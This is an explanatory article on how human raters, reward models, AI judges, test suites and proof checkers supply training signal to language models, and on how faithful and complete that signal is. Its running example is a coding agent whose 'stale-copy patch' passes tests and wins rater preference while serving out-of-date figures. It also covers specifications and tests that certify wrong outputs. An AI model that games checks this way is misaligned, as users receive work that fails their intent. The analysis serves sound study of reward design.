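# Human Raters, Reward Models and Automated Checks as Sources of Training Signal

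## How a judgement of an output becomes a training signal

A large language model gets most of its abilities from learning to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. This lets it continue almost any document, but it does not make the model do what a person asks. Developers therefore train it further, much of it through reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, something judges them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make outputs judged good more likely. The chat assistants that appeared in 2022 were trained this way, as were the coding agents and mathematical reasoning models that followed.

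The judge of an output, or signal source, can be a person, a model that predicts what a person would say, another AI that applies written instructions, or an ordinary computer program such as a test suite. Signal sources differ in how closely their verdicts match what the person who set the task wanted (faithfulness), how many kinds of task they can judge (coverage), and how much their mistakes grow once a model trains to score well on them (exploitability). These differences matter because the training algorithm uses only the verdict, so training does not encourage qualities the person wanted if the verdict does not reflect them.

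### The training loop

Engineers call the model under training the policy. For any prompt x, it assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible output y. In each round of training, the system picks a prompt and the policy generates several answers, which differ because the policy draws each word at random from its own probabilities. The signal source gives each answer a number, the reward. The algorithm then slightly adjusts the policy's parameters to make answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. This cycle repeats many thousands of times with new prompts.

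In *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the policy wrote sixteen answers to each prompt. If a judge gives 1 to four of the sixteen and 0 to the rest, the average reward is 0.25. The simplest version of the update subtracts this average from each reward, so each of the four good answers counts as +0.75 and each of the other twelve as −0.25. If all sixteen get the same reward, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that round. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) lists this loss of signal among the ordinary operating problems of such training.

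In imitation learning, people write good answers and training makes the model more likely to produce those exact words. Reinforcement learning uses answers the model generates itself, so it needs only a judge that can recognise a good one.

A policy that chases reward and nothing else can end up a long way from the model it started as, sometimes in strange places. The classic remedy is to charge it for the distance. The charge is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and its starting point, the reference model. To measure it, let the policy write an answer, look up how probable that answer is under the policy and under the reference model, subtract the logarithms, and average over many answers. In symbols, with π for the policy and π₀ for the reference model:

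KL(π ‖ π₀) = average, over answers y that π writes, of log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x)

Training then maximises

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where β is the price of drift.

If a prompt has only two possible answers, and the reference model gives each a probability of 50% while the policy gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.37 (using natural logarithms). If the reference model instead gives one answer a probability of one in a million and the policy gives it 50%, the divergence is about 6.2. The penalty is therefore mild when the policy shifts probability among answers the reference model would plausibly write, and severe when it often produces an answer the reference model almost never writes.

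Nathan Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of his online course on the subject, derives the policy that strikes the best balance between reward and penalty:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here r is the reward. The formula multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by a factor that grows with its reward, and Z rescales the results so that they add up to one. If two answers are equally likely and have rewards of 1 and 0, a β of 1 raises the better answer's probability from 50% to 73%, and a β of 0.1 raises it to more than 99.99%. Two answers with equal rewards keep the same odds relative to each other as before training, however good or bad they are.

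Training recipes have moved away from the penalty. Lambert reports that those for GLM-5 and for Kimi K2 through K3, two Chinese model families, omit it. He and his colleagues tried a small penalty in TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer's command line. It made collapses in training less severe but lowered the reward, so they set β to zero. Lambert links the move away from the penalty to the use of rewards that come from programs, which he considers much less prone to over-optimisation than reward models. Even without the penalty, a policy that learns only from its own outputs tends to settle on solutions close to where it began.

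### One request and two patches

A small example shows what information is available to each signal source. A company's sales report page takes eight seconds to open because the server adds up the year's orders from scratch on every visit. Someone asks a coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run commands, to make the page load faster without changing what it shows.

Two of the agent's attempts seem to work. The query patch rewrites the database query, so the page opens in one second and always shows current totals. The stale-copy patch saves a copy of the finished page and serves it for the next 24 hours. The page then opens in a tenth of a second, but an order that arrives at ten in the morning may not appear until the next day. The person asked for a page that shows what it showed before, which included that morning's orders, so the stale-copy patch fails the request. For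 the first few minutes, though, nobody could tell this from looking at the page.

The project has two automated tests. The first fills a small database with invented orders, opens the page and checks the totals. The second opens the page twice, to exclude start-up delays, and fails if the second visit takes more than two seconds. Neither test adds an order between visits, so the stale-copy patch passes both.

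### People

Researchers had trained machines on human ratings for years, mostly on simple problems. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) made the method work for modern neural networks. The team trained simulated robots and players of Atari video games. A contractor read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, watched two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and indicated which was better, that they were equally good, or that no comparison was possible. Each judgement took three to five seconds on average. The method was appealing because people can often recognise a behaviour that they could not demonstrate or easily describe in a formula, such as a backflip by a robot with an unfamiliar body.

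Christiano and colleagues asked contractors to compare pairs of clips. Their system gives the better clip a 1 and the other a 0, gives each clip a half for a tie, and discards pairs the contractor could not compare. They asked for comparisons rather than numerical scores because people found comparisons easier in some domains, and comparisons were equally useful for learning people's preferences.

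Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), after several years of smaller trials on tasks such as summarising text. They hired about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each prompt. Ranking saves time because an ordering of nine answers contains 36 pairwise verdicts. Two contractors agreed on a pair about 73% of the time, which the team considered high for such a hard task. Even so, this level of agreement means that one person's verdict is a noisy measure of what people in general would prefer.

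Users judge outputs too, mostly without meaning to. In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) collected conversations that the company's senior engineers had with a coding assistant during ordinary work. A language model then labelled each of the engineers' replies as positive, neutral or negative about what the assistant had just done. Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of replies were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Positive replies are rare because people tend to move straight on to the next problem once one is solved. The team then trained on the stretches of work labelled positive or negative, and the version that learns from preferences did not use the neutral ones.

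A paid rater who opens the two patched pages side by side sees the same totals on both, but the one with the stale-copy patch is faster. Unless the rater reads the code closely or thinks to enter a new order, they will probably prefer that patch, which is then recorded as a 1 and the other as a 0. The person who asked for the change is better placed to notice the problem, because they will keep using the page. But their first reply is likely to be their next request, which counts as neutral, and a complaint about a missing order may come days later in another conversation, with nothing to connect it to the patch.

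### Reward models

People cannot judge every output when training involves hundreds or thousands of hours of an agent's experience. Christiano and colleagues therefore used people's judgements to train a second neural network, which supplied the reward. People reviewed less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, which took between half an hour and five hours in total. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In its usual form, the policy trains on predictions of human judgement and seldom on the judgements themselves.

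For language models the reward model is normally a language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number. It takes in the prompt and one answer and returns a score, r. The difficulty is that nobody has told it what the score should be. The data contain only verdicts of the form "A is better than B". A rule that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 closes the gap. It gives each item a hidden strength p and assumes that

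P(A preferred to B) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

Strengths must be positive, so it is convenient to write each one as e to the power of a score r, which can be any number at all. Dividing the top and the bottom of the fraction by the strength of A then gives

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

as Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, shows step by step. The sigmoid function turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Chess ratings rest on the same idea: the gap between two players' Elo points estimates how likely one is to beat the other.

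Suppose the reward model gives the stale-copy patch a score of 2.0 and the query patch 1.2. The difference is 0.8, and sigmoid(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model predicts that a rater would choose the stale-copy patch 69% of the time. Fitting the model minimises a loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice. The loss is about 0.37 if the rater picked the stale-copy patch and about 1.17 if the rater picked the query patch. In the second case, the adjustment moves the two scores closer together, and enough such adjustments would reverse their order. Over tens of thousands of comparisons, the scores come to reproduce the raters' choices as closely as a single number per output allows.

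The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 102.0 and 101.2 would have given the same 69%, so a reward model's score has no natural zero. Ouyang and colleagues set one by shifting all the scores until the answers written by their contractors averaged 0. The formula also implies that raters almost never choose a much worse option, but people sometimes make mistakes even when the choice is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time.

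Once fitted, a reward model can score as many answers as training needs. Ouyang and colleagues first trained a model to imitate answers that people had written to about 13,000 prompts. They fitted the reward model on comparisons for 33,000 prompts, then ran reinforcement learning with the KL penalty on 31,000 more prompts that had no human labels. Their contractors preferred the answers of the resulting 175-billion-parameter model to those of the original GPT-3 about 85% of the time. They also preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original.

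In the example, the reward model receives the request, the code of the patch and perhaps the agent's summary of the patch, but it doesn't open the page. Its score depends on how raters judged similar-looking patches. If they tended to like short changes with a large speed-up and a confident explanation, it is quite possible for the wrong patch to score 0.8 higher. The scores are invented, but real reward models rely on this kind of evidence.

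### AI feedback

When developers first trained models with RLHF, only people could give reliable enough feedback. Lambert's *Synthetic Data & Distillation* describes how quickly this changed as models improved. In December 2022, Anthropic published an early and influential method that used an AI to judge harm. The method, described in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), relied on a "constitution" of 16 short principles in plain English, many of them variations on the question of which answer is less harmful.

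The method begins with an imitation stage, in which the model criticises and rewrites its own harmful answers and then trains on the rewritten versions. In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the policy writes two answers to a provocative prompt. A separate feedback model receives the conversation, one principle chosen at random, and the two answers as options (A) and (B) of a multiple-choice question. The system takes the probabilities that the feedback model assigns to "A" and "B" as the next token, rescales them to add up to one, and records the results, for example 0.8 and 0.2.

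These fractions then replace the human verdicts as training targets for a reward model. Bai and colleagues combined 182,831 AI comparisons on harmlessness with 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness, so their reward model predicted a blend of human and AI judgements. When they had the feedback model reason in writing before answering, it assigned near certainty to one option, so the policy learned to give more extreme answers. Limiting the recorded probabilities to between 40% and 60% worked better.

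A newer form of AI feedback scores each answer directly against a rubric, a list of criteria that usually carry weights. Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write between 7 and 20 criteria for every prompt in a collection of medical and scientific questions, working from a reference answer. A second model, the judge, then decided whether an answer met each criterion, yes or no. The reward is the total weight of the criteria met, divided by the total weight of them all:

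r(x, y) = Σ wⱼ · cⱼ(x, y) / Σ wⱼ

Here wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. The weights were 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for a pitfall, which was worded as something the answer avoids. Other schemes instead give a bad property a negative weight, as *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes.

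A rubric for the report page might look like this, with the verdicts of a judge that gets the code and a screenshot of each version:

| Criterion | Weight | Query patch | Stale-copy patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| The page shows the same figures and layout as before | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| The page loads in under two seconds | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| The change is short and readable | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| The change avoids showing out-of-date figures | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
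| Reward | | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Only the last criterion separates the two patches. If whoever wrote the rubric had not thought of out-of-date figures, both would score 1.00. The judge must also be able to find the 24-hour copy in the code, because the screenshots are identical.

Gunjal and colleagues tested an alternative in which the judge gets the whole rubric at once and returns a single mark from 1 to 10, rescaled to between 0 and 1. This did better overall than the weighted sum, although the weighted sum makes it easier to see where a score came from. On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, training with the single mark scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than training with a judge that had no rubric.

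The designers of an AI judge choose what it receives, which can be much more than text. For web pages, *The Verification Horizon* describes a judge that works from the source code and screenshots with a checklist of about 26 items per task. In its successor, one model writes a complete list of actions in advance (click here, fill in this form, scroll down), a program carries them out in a real browser and records the result, and a judge model scores frames of the recording. This set-up could catch the stale-copy patch without anyone reading the code, provided the list of actions included entering an order and reopening the page.

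### Programs

A programmatic verifier is a program that accepts or rejects an output. Using one to supply reward is an old idea in reinforcement learning, and researchers had tried it on language models from about 2022, for mathematical answers, running code and theorem proving. *Tulu 3* (November 2024), a paper on training open language models, gave the approach its current name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The method keeps the RLHF loop but replaces the reward model with a function that gives a fixed reward for a correct answer (10 in that paper) and zero otherwise. The KL penalty is still subtracted in both cases. The training set had about 15,000 school and competition mathematics problems and another 15,000 prompts with constraints on the answer that a program could check.

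The method spread fast because of two models that came out around that time. OpenAI previewed its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, with downloadable weights, in January 2025. Lambert, in *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, calls them the first to deploy this kind of training successfully, and the rest of the industry soon followed.

The simplest verifier matches answers. Lambert's example is a prompt that asks for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. The policy must put its final answer in an agreed format. The verifier extracts that answer and returns 1 if it equals 77 and 0 otherwise, ignoring the reasoning. Proof checking is stricter. The policy writes a proof in a formal language, and the checker accepts it only if every step follows from the rules.

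Code usually has no single right answer to match. Lambert recalls that the original plan was to call the method RL with ground truth rewards, and that the name changed because a checking function can accept many solutions, including ones nobody had written down. For code, the checking function is normally a set of tests, and the reward is 1 if they all pass or, in some set-ups, the fraction that pass.

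*The Verification Horizon* describes how to build such tasks for coding agents in bulk from the code-sharing site GitHub. The pipeline takes a change that a project accepted as the solution to a reported problem, separates the fix from the tests submitted with it, and restores the project to its state before the fix. The tests must fail on this old version and pass with the fix, which guards against tests that pass whatever the agent does. The agent then gets the old version and a description of the problem, and the test result is its reward.

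The report page meets this standard. The timing test fails on the original eight-second page and passes with a proper fix. It also passes with the stale-copy patch, so both patches earn 1. Rewarding an output that does not give the person what they wanted is an accepted error, and it can affect training even if the verifier scores the bad patch no higher than the good one. Suppose that before training, sixteen attempts include eight that fail the tests, five stale copies and three proper query patches. Under Lambert's formula with a small β, say 0.05, the failures almost disappear and the ratio of stale copies to proper query patches stays at five to three. The share of stale copies therefore rises from 31% to just over 62%.

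### Mixed signals

As of 2026, developers seldom rely on one source of signal. According to Lambert, reasoning models trained mainly with verifiers still receive a good deal of RLHF. Zhang and colleagues write that a training run can use learned evaluators and programmatic verifiers separately or together. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, call rule-based and model-based rewards complementary, because reward models pick up qualities that are hard to write as rules.

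Combining sources of training signal does not always improve results. In a *Tulu 3* experiment, adding a reward model's score to the verifier's reward worked less well than using the verifier's reward alone. The paper attributes this to noise from the reward model. Its final recipe trained on preferences first and then on verifiable rewards.

Later designs mix the sources inside a single reward. Gunjal and colleagues point out that RLVR is a special case of their formula, a rubric with one criterion that a program decides, so nothing prevents a longer rubric from containing both kinds of criterion. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) does this with a tag on each criterion. Where a program can extract the relevant content and compare it with a known target, the program decides; where the criterion turns on meaning, an AI judge does. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models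 to answer questions about images, blends a 0-or-1 check of the final answer with a rubric score:

R = α · R_answer + (1 − α) · R_rubric

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the answer check counts. It also treats a confirmed pitfall as a veto that cancels the credit from both parts.

On the report page, with α at one half and no veto, the query patch scores 1 and the stale-copy patch scores 0.875. With β at 0.05, even this small gap of 0.125 multiplies the odds in favour of the query patch by about twelve, and the share of stale copies after training falls from just over 62% to about 12%. With the veto, it falls to almost zero. If the rubric has no line about out-of-date figures, the two patches tie again and the share returns to just over 62%.

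## Faithfulness: whether the signal tracks what was wanted

The stale-copy patch earned full reward, and both tests returned the right result for what they check. The mistake came earlier, and finding it requires distinguishing four things that people often confuse. The intent is what the person wanted, including anything they did not write down. Here, they wanted a fast page that showed this morning's orders. The written instruction is the request the agent received. The criterion is the rule that the signal source applies, in this case the two tests. The verdict is the resulting pass or fail.

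The signal can diverge from what was wanted at each step. The person did not say whether hour-old figures would do. The tests left out new orders. Even a sound criterion can produce a wrong verdict. If the test machine is busy, for example, the query patch may take 2.1 seconds on the second visit and fail. A human rater's criterion is unwritten and may be as crude as which page opens faster. A reward model adds another step because it predicts a verdict that nobody gave.

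Faithfulness covers every step from intent to verdict, judged on outputs from a policy that has not yet trained against the source. Hardly any studies measure all of this, because the intent is seldom recorded. Researchers instead compare one rater with another, a judge with a panel, or a test with the text of the task, and each comparison covers only some of the steps.

### Accepted errors and rejected successes

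The stale-copy patch is an accepted error, and rewarding such errors trains the policy to repeat them. The opposite mistake is a rejected success, an output that meets the intent but goes unrewarded, like the query patch on a busy machine. Rejected successes train the policy away from good answers.

The same checker does more harm when the policy is weaker. Suppose a checker passes 5% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones. If a policy writes 1,000 answers and 200 are right, the checker rewards 180 right answers and 40 wrong ones, so about 82% of the rewarded answers are correct. If 600 are right, the checker rewards 540 right answers and 20 wrong ones, so about 96% of the rewarded answers are correct.

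| Share of the policy's answers that are right | Share of rewarded answers that are right | Share of unrewarded answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 27% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 82% | 3% |
| 60% | 96% | 14% |
| 90% | 99% | 49% |

A pass multiplies the odds that an answer is right by the ratio of the checker's pass rates for right and wrong answers, here 0.90 / 0.05 = 18, so odds of 1 to 4 become 18 to 4. If the policy is very weak, most of the reward still goes to wrong answers. The last column shows that once a policy is right nine times in ten, about half of the answers the checker rejects are correct.

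The example keeps the 5% fixed. In practice, that figure is an average over the wrong answers the policy writes, and training can raise it far above 5%.

A wrong verdict affects training only if it changes how the answers to one prompt compare with each other, because the algorithm computes its update from those differences. *Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng et al., 2026) shows that a judge can score every answer to a task too high or too low by the same amount without changing the update. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2026) applies this to tests. Tests that reject every reasonable answer only waste computing, since the whole group scores 0. Tests that reject only some of the right answers do more damage, because the update then favours answers that happen to match a detail that wasn't in the task.

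### How far people agree

Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed on about 73% of pairs in 2022, and later studies found similar rates, even among experts. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts from a pool of 16 judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time, more often on law than on the arts.

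The paper treats 71.4% as a practical ceiling for any model that learns from these labels, but the ceiling seems to be higher, which would leave its own model's 65.7% further from the limit. Suppose that one report in each pair is better, and that each expert picks it with the same probability, independently of the others. For two experts to agree 71.4% of the time, each must be right about 83% of the time, and the majority of three experts would then be right about 92% of the time. A model that always picked the better report would therefore match the majority on about 92% of pairs. The true ceiling depends on how much of the disagreement is error and how much is a difference in taste, which can't be determined from agreement rates alone.

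Some of the disagreement comes from individual raters being inconsistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of answers twice, three days apart. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 74% where their first preference had been strong and 59% where it had been slight. The sample is tiny, but it suggests people contradict themselves about as often as Ouyang and colleagues' contractors contradicted each other.

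The choice of raters matters too. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, reanalysed a public collection of 10,461 comparisons, each judged by two crowd workers and two domain experts. Even on the 2,885 easier comparisons on which the crowd workers agreed with each other and so did the experts, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Yet both groups' verdicts produced the same ranking of the six language models that had written the answers.

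These figures all compare opinions with other opinions, but factual claims allow a stricter check. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, compared ratings of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini with reference labels from high-quality raters. Ordinary online raters matched the reference label 75.1% of the time, a majority vote of several raters 80.6%, and an AI rater with a search engine 87.7%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI rater was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the human majority. Sending just those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Combining people with the AI rater helped because they evidently found different sentences hard.

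### How well reward models and AI judges match people

Tests of reward models usually supply answers of known quality and check whether the model gives the best one the highest score. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,865 prompts, most with one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%. The best model at the time, a small reward model from the developer Skywork, averaged 84%. It chose the on-topic answer 98% of the time, but chose the answer that followed a precise instruction, such as avoiding the letter u, only 66% of the time. Claude Opus 4, acting as an AI judge, scored 42% on those instructions, which a few lines of code could have checked without error.

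A high score in one domain may not carry over to another. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can pick the better of two long research reports of similar length. The same Skywork model was right 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Seven general-purpose language models with no special training scored between 75% and 92%. The comparison probably favours the general-purpose models somewhat, because the reference labels came from scores that other AI judges gave using detailed rubrics, and people removed only the labels they clearly disagreed with.

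*ClinConsensus* (2026) compared two AI judges with two groups of physicians on 82,500 decisions about whether an answer met a criterion in a medical rubric. The judges' agreement with the physicians ranged from 0.74 to 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement. Both judges agreed more with one group of physicians than with the other, so a judge's measured accuracy depends partly on which physicians it is compared with.

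AI judges agree with one another more than people do. In *TaP* (2025), people agreed with each other on just under 80% of 300 pairs, while AI annotators agreed on more than 90%. This higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean the AI judges are more accurate, since models trained on similar data can make the same mistakes. Jha found that three open-weight judges all reversed their choice on 24% to 45% of comparisons when the same two answers appeared in the opposite order. All three also sided with the crowd workers more often than with the experts.

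*The Verification Horizon* describes AI judges that ranked models much as people did but disagreed with people on most single comparisons. The Qwen Team had two judge models score web pages that eight models had built for 671 tasks, and compared the scores with human annotations. The Spearman correlation between the judges' rankings of the eight models and the human ranking (1 means identical rankings) was 0.81 for one judge and 0.91 for the other. A second statistic in the same results implies that the judges put 24 or 25 of the 28 possible pairs of models in the same order as people. On comparisons between two models' pages for the same task, the judges agreed with people only 34% to 41% of the time, and the judge whose overall ranking was closer to the human one agreed less often.

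Agreement below one half is odd, because a judge that did worse than chance would be unlikely to rank the models correctly. Presumably one side often called a tie where the other picked a winner, which counts as disagreement. Even without ties, a judge can rank models more reliably than it judges single comparisons, because its errors average out over many tasks. Suppose model A builds a better page than model B on 70% of tasks, and the judge picks the better page only 60% of the time. The judge then prefers A on 54% of tasks (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4), which is enough to rank A above B about 98% of the time over 671 tasks.

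Training depends on the judge's individual verdicts, because it compares each page only with the others that the policy wrote for the same prompt. If the judge puts 40% of the pairs in the wrong order, training often reinforces the worse page. Over many prompts, random errors largely cancel and mostly slow learning, but systematic errors, such as a bias towards longer code, add up. A ranking of models won't reveal that bias if the models all write code of similar length.

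Some evidence suggests that a policy can learn from a judge with low agreement. Yao and colleagues trained a coding agent on scores for unfinished attempts, using rubrics derived from earlier test results. These scores agreed with the tests on only about 60% to 65% of pairs, but the agent solved 51.6% of held-out tasks, against 49.7% for an agent trained on the tests themselves. High agreement doesn't guarantee a good policy either. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on static tests than judges that answered directly, but they usually produced worse policies.

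### How often tests match the task

A test suite applies the same criterion every time, apart from the occasional flaky run, so most of its errors come from the criterion itself. Coding agents train on GitHub tasks whose tests a developer wrote to confirm one particular fix. Before including a task, dataset builders usually check that its tests fail on the old code and pass with that fix. This shows that the reward is attainable, but not that other correct fixes will earn it or that wrong ones won't.

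The Qwen Team examined whether the instruction is clear enough to work from and whether the tests fit the instruction. Some instructions referred to private Slack discussions, and some tests required a typo in the expected output. The team built an AI judge to find such tasks and scored it against human annotations using F1, which counts both misses and false alarms. The versions they tried scored 91% to 95% on clarity but only 75% to 81% on whether the tests fit the instruction, and the version that scored 81% had the original fix to consult. Fit is harder to judge because it requires working out what the tests actually cover, and mismatches are often subtle.

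Several audits have since counted the mismatches. Two cover SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, benchmarks that developers use to compare coding agents and that come from GitHub in the same way. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each task that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a similar audit of SWE-Bench Pro, with AI agents and engineers working in parallel. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) had two AI judges read each task and its tests, and flagged a task only when both judges thought the tests would reject some reasonable correct fix. Zhang, Xu and colleagues audited SWE-Gym, a collection built for training, and counted a test as too strict only if it rejected an alternative fix that an AI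 agent had written to follow the task description.

| Tasks | Auditor | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, the 138 that o3 did not solve consistently | OpenAI | At least 59.4% have flawed tests or descriptions |
| SWE-bench Verified, all 500 | Aggarwal and Hu | 23% have tests that are too strict |
| SWE-Bench Pro, all 731 public tasks | OpenAI | About 30% are broken in some way |
| SWE-Bench Pro, all 731 public tasks | Aggarwal and Hu | 35% have tests that are too strict |
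| SWE-Gym, 2,001 tasks | Zhang, Xu and colleagues | 55% have a test that rejects correct fixes |

In one typical case, the task is to stop a date-entry tool from crashing when someone enters a very large year, but the test passes only if the code returns exactly the string "0-0-0", which the description never mentions. In another, the tests import a function called get_annotation, so a working solution with a different function name fails before the tests check its behaviour. Other tests cover more than the task describes, as when a developer fixed three problems in a single change and the tests cover all three, although the task describes only one.

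The first figure in the table, 59.4%, is so high partly because OpenAI looked only at tasks that a strong model kept failing, and many of a strong model's failures are correct solutions that the tests rejected. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. Zhang, Xu and colleagues found the same pattern in training data. In a sample of SWE-Gym tasks, 74% of those that a small model never solved had a test that rejects correct fixes, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. These rates are based on AI judgments. Two team members checked 45 of the flagged test conditions by hand and upheld 33, so the true rates may be somewhat lower, though they upheld all eight from never-solved tasks.

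Stronger evidence comes from changing the task or the test and checking whether the results change. Adding one sentence to a SWE-Gym task description to state a missing requirement raised the small model's successes from zero to seven in eight attempts. Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the over-strict tests, then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed them. Of these, 61% passed. When they forced the model to loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, only 29% of the failed patches passed.

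The test is not always clearly at fault. The developers who demanded a particular error message may have had good reason to want that wording, so the test can match their intent exactly. The task is unfair because the agent receives only the written instruction, so Zhang, Xu and colleagues left almost all the tests alone and repaired the descriptions.

Wrong patches that pass are harder to count, because proving a patch wrong requires an example of it failing. Zhang, Xu and colleagues counted a patch as wrong only if a script ran correctly on the old code and on the official fix but gave a different result with the patch. By this strict standard, 26% of 1,854 passing patches were wrong, and the AI judges could not agree that a further 37% were correct. The share of wrong patches was between 19% and 36% whether the small model passed the task once in eight attempts or every time. If the checker's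 error rates were fixed, a much smaller share of passing patches would have been wrong on the easier tasks, as in the 5%-and-10% example. So a wrong patch must be more likely to pass on easy tasks, perhaps because it fixes the reported case but breaks something nearby that no test covers.

Stricter tests can create the opposite error, rejecting correct patches. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that stronger tests written by the SWE-ABS project for SWE-bench Verified rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed before. Before reaching that figure, the project's researchers had to remove or rewrite new tests on 53 of the 500 tasks because those tests were tied to the official fix. Repairing tasks also takes a lot of work. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), an automated audit sent 387 of the 731 tasks back to engineers, and about 30 of those could not be fixed by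 editing the task.

Some flawed tests barely affect training. In three runs that Zhang, Xu and colleagues traced, flawed tasks that the model never solved gave almost no signal, because all eight attempts scored 0. But flawed tasks that it sometimes solved supplied about a fifth of the groups of attempts from which it learned. Dropping tasks with a zero pass rate, a common precaution, does not remove the ones it sometimes solves.

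### Proof checkers and the statements they check

Proof checkers are the extreme case, because they almost never misjudge whether a criterion has been met. Lean is a programming language in which people and machines write mathematical proofs. Subramanian (2026), in *Lecture 14*, explains that a small program called the kernel checks every proof, so nobody has to trust whatever produced it. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, adds that other programs can check the same proof independently. Dafny does something similar for ordinary code. The programmer writes a specification, a formal statement of what the program must guarantee, and an automatic verifier tries to prove that the code meets it. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, point out that a verifier covers all inputs, whereas a test suite tries only a few. If the policy can't edit the specification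 or insert unproved assumptions, the remaining errors come from mismatches between the formal statement and what the person meant.

One of Ma and colleagues' examples is a method that finds a number x in a list and returns its position i, or the length of the list if x is absent. Its specification has three clauses:

1. i lies between 0 and the length of the list.
2. If i is less than the length, the item at position i is x.
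3. No item before position i is x.

If the author forgets the third clause, a program that always returns the length of the list satisfies the specification. The first clause holds, and the second never applies because i is never less than the length. The verifier would certify this program as correct for every possible input, even though it never finds anything.

In practice, mistakes in formal specifications sometimes let incorrect programs pass verification. *MutDafny* (2025) describes a verified program that still verifies after a block of code is deleted, even though it then always returns an empty list. *DafnyCert* (2026) cites a study that found ten specification bugs in six verified systems, and each bug let an incorrect program through. *claimcheck* (2026) uses 182 small examples that all pass the verifier, although the formal contract in each disagrees with the plain-English requirement.

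*DafnyCert* calls a specification weak if two programs can both satisfy it and give different outputs for the same valid input. Running two such programs is enough to demonstrate the weakness. A weak specification is not always a mistake, though. If the person doesn't mind which copy of x the search finds, a specification that allows any of them is faithful, and a stricter one would reject good programs.

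Mathematics has the same difficulty. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes a problem that asks for a proof of an inequality and for the cases in which the two sides are equal. The Lean version omits the equality cases, so a proof of the inequality alone earns full credit. Another statement omits the condition that a space has finitely many dimensions. The theorem is false without that condition, so no correct proof exists, and a policy that solves the intended problem gets no reward. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found 16 unprovable problems in one widely used collection, some of them caused by missing brackets. Lean's conventions can also give a statement that looks right a different meaning. For example, subtraction on its natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 5 equals 0.

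*Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of formal statements that includes open problems, sorts such errors by where they arise. Most come from translation into Lean. Some were already in the source, because a typo was copied from paper to paper or the original author wrote something other than what they meant. Even a faithful translation then gives the wrong statement to prove.

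## Coverage: what each source can and cannot judge

A source can be accurate on everything it judges and still leave most of what people want unjudged. Lean's kernel, for example, almost never accepts an invalid proof, but it cannot evaluate a wedding speech. Coverage includes both breadth, the range of tasks on which a source can give a useful verdict, and depth, the range of aspects of one output that can change the verdict.

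An engineer could make the timing test for the sales report page more detailed by loading the page a thousand times over a slow connection and comparing the results to the millisecond. But neither of the page's two tests measures maintainability, which is how easily another developer can understand and change the code later. The agent could write the query patch as a twelve-line query with sensible names, or as four hundred lines spread over five files, with the sales-tax rate typed into each. Both versions would open the page in a second and show the right totals, so both would earn 1. But if the tax rate changed and somebody updated only four of the five files, the longer version could show wrong totals.

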